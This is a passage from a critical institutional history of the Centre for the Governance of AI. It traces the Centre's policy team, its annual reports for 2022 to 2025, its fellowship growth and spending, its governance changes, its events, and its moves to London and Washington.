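- **Compute governance.** Governments might use control over computing power to monitor what AI systems can do, restrict access to them, or pick out high-risk systems for closer scrutiny. Anderljung first wanted to know whether computing power was an especially useful point of control.
- **Corporate governance.** The team would ask how leading AI companies should manage risk, how their boards could oversee managers, and what they could learn from other industries.
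- **Regulation.** The team would study which rules adopted now would help with later and more advanced systems. One question was whether regulators should target foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which developers build other products.

Anderljung also described several ways the team could work. It might start from a good outcome, such as an effective international treaty, and work backwards to the policies that would make it more likely. It might prepare for a particular event, such as US government spending on AI at the scale of the Apollo programme. It would also assess existing proposals, such as making it easier for skilled workers to immigrate.

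Dafoe's 2020 essay had favoured breadth, but Anderljung was now choosing a few "bets" and planned to review them later. The small team consisted of Anderljung, Jonas Schuett on corporate governance and Lennart Heim on compute. They hoped to add two Research Scholars, who hold one-year visiting positions at GovAI.

The policy team post drew more interest on the EA Forum than the relaunch post, with 107 points and 11 comments compared with 53 points and no comments, according to the forum's list of posts about GovAI. But many of the comments were about careers. An undergraduate asked whether GovAI had openings for undergraduates, and Anderljung said that it had employed some as research assistants and might accept especially promising ones as fellows. He thought GovAI was generally better suited to people who already knew the field or had relevant experience in another. Other readers offered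 advice, and someone from Rethink Priorities, another research organisation, mentioned its own fellowships.

Another reader asked whether GovAI would respond to more government consultations and how it would keep up with areas of regulation as different as finance and data protection. Anderljung replied that it had answered three official requests for input since May, two from the United States and one from Britain. He and Schuett had also spent a few months that spring on secondment to the British government's Brexit Opportunities Unit, where they worked on AI regulation. He admitted GovAI would struggle to build expertise in every area.

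The British submission, *Future of Compute Review* (Heim and Anderljung, 2022), is public. It is GovAI's response to a call for evidence about the country's computing needs, and is dated four days after the team's announcement. Officials could get GovAI's advice directly from the submission, while the forum post was more useful to potential applicants. The version of the announcement on GovAI's website omits the readers' questions and has a general line about regular hiring instead of the August deadlines.

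### The 2022 annual report

GovAI published its *Annual Report 2022* on 26 April 2023. It had put the text of earlier reports directly on its website, but this one is a designed document that readers have to download. The web page has a picture of the report, a download button and a sentence offering "useful information about our team, programmes, and activities in 2022". It has no figures and no comment thread, so readers can't post corrections there.

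GovAI hosted 12 fellows in 2022, according to its report for 2023. It wrote in its *Summer Fellowship 2022 Wrap Up* (2022) that some of the summer fellows had used their three months to extend earlier work, while others had tried subjects that were completely new to them.

GovAI's blog posts were also becoming more practical. In January 2022 it published a post on how AI companies should decide whether and how to share their large models. An April post argued that the National AI Research Resource, a US plan to give researchers shared access to data and computing power, should also provide structured access to AI models. Structured access lets researchers use a model under controlled conditions without receiving a copy. GovAI answered two American consultations that year, one of them on this plan.

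## Reports and events of an independent institute, 2023 to 2025

GovAI also published its next three annual reports as downloadable documents, but it organised them in a new way and wrote them when governments were asking for advice. In 2023 Britain held the first global AI Safety Summit, and the United States issued a long executive order on AI. Ben Garfinkel, now GovAI's permanent director, wrote in the *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* that policymakers had "quite abruptly" woken up to what AI might do. He added that governments and companies were unsure how to respond and were struggling to hire experts.

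### Progress and ambitions

In the 2023 report, GovAI divided its news into research, talent development, policy engagement and organisational capacity. For each area, it described its progress in the past year and its ambitions for the next. It also reported its spending and listed its outputs. GovAI used the same format in its *Annual Report 2024* (2025) and *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

This lets readers compare GovAI's ambitions for one year with its progress in the next report. In the 2023 report, for example, GovAI said that it depended on a small number of funders, of which Open Philanthropy was the largest, and that it expected to hire a full-time fundraiser in 2024. In the 2024 report, it mentioned no such hire and expected to make one in 2025. In the 2025 report, it named a dozen new operations staff, none of them a fundraiser, and dropped the ambition without comment. One possible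 reason is that the hire had become less urgent. GovAI had written in the 2023 report that it was about to secure enough money from Open Philanthropy to cover most of its expenses for two years.

GovAI kept several larger promises from the 2024 report. It moved to London, started a fellowship in Washington and took on more than 60 fellows. It had also planned a fellowship for senior visitors in 2025, but the next report doesn't mention one. In September 2026, GovAI's job advert *Talent Program Manager* still described a senior visitor programme as something the new employee might try.

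GovAI's claims about its output are harder to confirm. It called 2023 and 2024 its most productive years yet, and 2025 its most productive year for research. Its lists of papers and reports don't show this growth. They include 37 for the 15 months covered by the 2023 report, 29 for 2024 (excluding one duplicate) and 28 for 2025. The rate stayed a little under two and a half a month, although the research team grew from 11 to 17 people during 2025. The lists may be incomplete, and a count treats short and long papers the same, but GovAI offered no other measure.

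Some work also appears in two reports. The 2023 report, which GovAI published in July 2024, lists output up to the end of March 2024, and the next report covers all of 2024. Eleven titles are in both reports, mostly because of this overlap. They include the papers *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* and *Visibility into AI Agents* and two opinion articles. A twelfth work, Jonas Schuett's paper on why AI companies need internal auditors, is in both under slightly different titles.

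GovAI introduced the lists in its 2023 and 2024 reports with the same sentence, which credited its researchers with "over 60 research outputs" since the last update. The lists have 59 entries in the 2023 report and 50 in the 2024 report, counting blog posts, articles and policy advice as well as papers. GovAI probably reused the sentence without counting again.

### Fellows, applications and spending

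GovAI's figures show how fast it grew. The staff numbers include people in visiting positions.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal Fellows | 12 | 24 | 36 | 81 |
| Fellowship applications | – | 670 | 9,700 | 18,000 |
| Spending | – | $3.9 million | $6.07 million | $11.9 million |
| Full-time staff at year end | – | about 20 | 30 | 40 |

The number of fellows for 2025 is uncertain. Garfinkel wrote 74 in his opening letter, but the section on talent development lists 81, and GovAI didn't explain the difference. The better figure for the series is 81, because GovAI used it in its own comparisons. It reported a 125% increase on the previous year's 36, and said that about 100 fellows in 2026 would be an increase of nearly 25%.

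Applications to the fellowship rose more than 14-fold in 2024. GovAI took this as evidence of growing interest in the field, and noted that more mid- and late-career people were applying. Interest surely grew, but such a large jump in one year suggests that GovAI may also have changed how it advertised the fellowship or took applications. Garfinkel wrote that applications had grown more than 100-fold in three years, which would mean fewer than 100 in 2021. That is well below the 2019 total, so he was measuring from a low point.

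GovAI accepted almost 4% of fellowship applicants in 2023 but under 0.5% in each of the next two years. According to its *Privacy Policy* (2026), GovAI now uses an AI tool to help sort and assess applications, and staff remain involved in the decisions.

GovAI's evidence that the fellowship worked also improved. In the 2024 report, it relied on a survey in which the average former fellow estimated that the programme had advanced their career by a year and increased their future impact by 50%. The next year, GovAI reported that about 60% of former fellows had a longer-term job in AI governance a year after finishing, which is easier to verify than fellows' own estimates of how the programme had affected them. But GovAI had no comparison group, and people who can win one of so few places might have found such jobs anyway.

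Spending almost doubled in 2025. Staff, including fellows, accounted for about 60% of spending in both 2024 and 2025. The share spent on offices and equipment rose from about 10% to about 20%, or from roughly $0.6 million to $2.4 million, partly because GovAI was fitting out its London office. The breakdown for 2023 isn't directly comparable, since GovAI combined contractors with staff that year. In 2025, GovAI also completed its first audit, which covered its 2024 accounts.

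### The separation from Effective Ventures

GovAI's fiscal sponsor was now called Effective Ventures, a charitable group that included the Centre for Effective Altruism. In the 2023 report, GovAI said it would separate from Effective Ventures in 2024, and that independence would help it build a global presence.

In its next report, GovAI described the separation as a "major milestone" that had not disrupted its programmes. It set up an American charity and a British nonprofit company that the charity controls. Its operations team more than doubled, partly to take over the work that Effective Ventures had done.

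GovAI also turned its advisory board into a formal board of directors. Toby Ord, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley stayed. Allan Dafoe and Ajeya Cotra left, and GovAI thanked both warmly for their work. Their departure removed two conflicts of interest, though GovAI didn't mention any. Dafoe had gone to DeepMind, and Cotra had joined the advisory board from Open Philanthropy.

GovAI considered dozens of candidates for the new board and chose two people with long-standing links to its work. Jeffrey Ding, who wrote the ChinAI newsletter, had been a GovAI researcher and was teaching political science at George Washington University. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh had been the founding executive director of CSER, the Cambridge centre that worked with GovAI on the *Malicious Use* report.

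The 2024 report also has a new disclaimer, above its list of policy advice, that the recommendations "reflect the views of individual GovAI researchers, rather than the views of the organization". The 2023 report has a similar list, with two of the same documents, but no disclaimer. GovAI gave no reason for the change, but the disclaimer let it publish its researchers' advice without having to defend that advice as an institution.

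GovAI then applied the distinction more widely. In its 2024 report, it wrote that "we" had offered AI companies independent research. In the equivalent passage of the 2025 report, it replaced "we" with "GovAI researchers". The 2025 report has no separate list of policy advice. By November 2026, GovAI was telling applicants that "researchers do their own policy engagement".

### Writing for decision-makers

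GovAI's description of its mission changed along with its audience. In 2021 it wanted to build a global research community. In the 2024 report its mission was to help institutions make better decisions about AI governance, and in the 2025 report it was to help "decision-makers" through the transition to advanced AI.

Garfinkel also changed how he wrote about risk. In his letter for 2023, he mentioned warnings that AI could threaten human survival. A year later, he wrote that people might struggle to control the technology, as one concern among several. In his letter for 2025, he listed harms ranging from "economic dislocation to threats to national security", and gave equal attention to getting useful AI systems developed quickly and adopted widely. GovAI still studied severe risks, such as biological weapons, but the 2025 letter left out the effective altruist ideas that had drawn many of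 its early readers.

GovAI had once counted newspapers that covered its work as evidence of its influence. In its 2023 report, it instead pointed out that witnesses before both houses of the US Congress had cited its paper on regulating frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. In 2024 Markus Anderljung became a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Such citations and official roles are stronger evidence of access to decision-makers than press coverage, but they don't show that GovAI changed a decision.

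Some of the research gave policymakers figures they could use directly. GovAI highlighted a report by Luca Righetti on how to turn tests of an AI system's biological knowledge into an estimate of risk. Righetti supposed that AI raised by 10 percentage points the share of science graduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack. Under these assumptions, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1%, adding about 12,000 expected deaths a year. Six specialists and five expert forecasters reviewed the report and reached similar central estimates, but all the forecasts were highly uncertain.

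GovAI also published short pieces on its website for readers who wouldn't read a whole paper. It called them "blog posts" in the 2023 report and "short analysis" in the 2024 report. One, published before the Paris summit of February 2025, set out three outcomes that would make the summit a success. Anderljung and Paul Scharre wrote for *Foreign Affairs* in 2023 on preventing an AI catastrophe, and other researchers wrote for *Foreign Policy* and the legal site *Lawfare*. Sam Manning, an economics researcher, published work in 2025 in *Noema* and through the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank.

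The fellowship wrap-ups, which presented fellows' projects at the end of each programme, had a narrower purpose. They could help fellows become known and show applicants what to expect. GovAI largely copied the introductions from one post to the next. In the *DC Fall Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up*, for example, it thanked supervisors for their guidance "this summer".

In its 2023 report, GovAI promised to communicate better, with clearer summaries and "compelling presentations" of its work. It then hired Stephen Clare as a research manager, whose duties included leading its efforts to spread its research. In the 2024 report, GovAI made almost the same promise and added that it expected to do more on its website, on social media and with journalists.

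In its 2025 report, GovAI doesn't say what came of this. Its index of short analyses lists 11 dated 2023, eight dated 2024 and four dated 2025, which suggests that it published fewer of them. Researchers may have briefed officials in person instead. GovAI reported a growing number of requests for expert input in 2025, and such work produces little public writing.

### Closed meetings and larger events

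GovAI's public seminars also became rarer. Its seminar page lists four events in 2023. Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy presented a draft paper on how quickly AI might advance, and Lauren Kahn of the Council on Foreign Relations discussed military AI. Daron Acemoğlu returned to talk about his new book, and GovAI held a webinar on its own proposals for regulating frontier AI. The page lists two events in 2024, the last a talk by Ding about his book in December, and none in 2025. The page is a selection, so there may have been others.

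GovAI was also holding more private meetings. In 2024 it organised a roundtable on Britain's role in international AI governance and another on computing power with Chatham House, a foreign policy institute. It also ran a workshop on planned British legislation with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank. In September 2025 it brought together 10 to 15 experts to discuss, among other things, whether Britain could mediate between the United States and China. That meeting followed the Chatham House Rule, under which people may repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it.

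Holding the roundtables in private lets officials speak more freely, but outsiders learn much less. GovAI's annual reports list the date, the partner and the questions, but not how participants answered them. By contrast, anyone could read the full transcript of Acemoğlu's disagreement with Joseph Stiglitz in 2020.

GovAI said more about the content of a conference in San Francisco in November 2024. It was about the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which AI companies had made at a summit in Seoul that year. The companies had agreed to publish safety frameworks that explain what level of risk they would consider unacceptable and how they will stay below it. GovAI counted 51 accepted papers and 100 participants from these companies, universities and civil society. GovAI had planned a large academic meeting of this kind for 2022 but apparently never held it.

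GovAI organised the event with Britain's AI Safety Institute (AISI), a government body now called the AI Security Institute. Both GovAI and the UK government described GovAI as a co-host, but the government added that AISI was leading the event. Attendance was by invitation only, but AISI published the call for submissions in advance and said that it intended to publish most of the submissions afterwards.

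On 10 November 2025, GovAI held an event at its London office to mark two years since the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park. The speakers included Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI; Victoria Krakovna, a scientist at Google DeepMind; and Jade Leung, the prime minister's AI adviser, AISI's chief technology officer and GovAI's first doctoral graduate. People from Anthropic and the British company Faculty AI joined a former prime ministerial adviser on a panel. GovAI named all the speakers in its annual report, which it hadn't done for the roundtables, but again didn't describe what they said. The list mainly shows who would accept GovAI's invitation. Its speakers in 2019 had been mostly academics and researchers, but in 2025 they included a serving minister.

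### London and Washington

GovAI announced in its 2024 report that it would move from Oxford to London. It expected to find more potential staff there and to be closer to policymakers and other organisations, though it admitted that the move would disrupt its employees' lives. It opened the office in King's Cross in April 2025, slightly ahead of schedule, and held a launch party that June. It wanted the office to serve the whole field by hosting visiting researchers and regular events.

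GovAI was slower to build up its work in Washington. In its 2023 report, it said it hoped to hire one or two policy researchers there during 2024. A year later it admitted that it had spent "comparatively less time" with American policymakers than with others. It started its first Washington fellowship in October 2025 and hired two Research Scholars that year to work on US policy.

GovAI's accounts differ on when the Washington office opened. In its 2025 report, written in early 2026, GovAI said it was still establishing the office. But in *Head of US Policy*, a job advert from later in 2026, it said it had launched the office "last year". It may have been counting from the first fellowship. According to the advert, GovAI had six researchers on US policy and might eventually have dozens.

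GovAI adapted its research and programmes to this audience. Amelia Michael estimated that a large data centre would cost about the same in the United States and the United Arab Emirates. Energy was cheaper in the United States, but construction cost more and permits took longer. American companies interested in the Emirates therefore probably had other motives, such as subsidies or a wish to guard against delays at home. Michael called the estimates provisional because nobody had yet built a data centre that large in the Emirates.

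In 2026 GovAI described its Washington fellowship as "bipartisan" and offered a free part-time course on AI policy to people working in the US government and think tanks. It switched to American spelling starting with the 2024 report, and also revised the summaries of older posts on its website, changing "democratisation" to "democratization" in one of them.

### Rebranding and the newsletter in 2026

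GovAI said in the 2025 report that it would update its branding, website and "public communication pipelines" in 2026 so that its research would reach decision-makers more effectively. In February 2026, according to Longterm Wiki's saved copy of the homepage, the hidden text labels on several press logos named the wrong publications. For example, a link to an article in *The Atlantic* was labelled *The New York Times*.

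By November some changes were visible. GovAI was using its short name more often, and had replaced the full name with it in the copyright line on newer pages, but kept the full name for its legal entities. The website had separate sections for analysis and updates, whereas an older index mixed research posts with annual reports and fellowship news. The homepage featured recent work on autonomous drones, outside assessment of AI companies and government employees' use of AI. GovAI doesn't seem to have announced a rebrand or said whether the plan is complete. It hasn't published figures showing whether more decision-makers now read its work.

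There is still no evidence of a regular GovAI newsletter. The website's main menu had no newsletter section in November, and the privacy policy's mention of newsletters may be standard wording for any mailing list.

As with ChinAI in earlier years, the regular newsletter is a staff member's own. Jonas Schuett, who now uses the name Jonas Freund, writes one about how AI companies manage risk. It had reached at least 31 issues by 2026, according to Reletter's directory page, *AI Risk Management Newsletter*. One issue covered a new Anthropic model, an OpenAI paper on industrial policy and Meta's latest safety framework.
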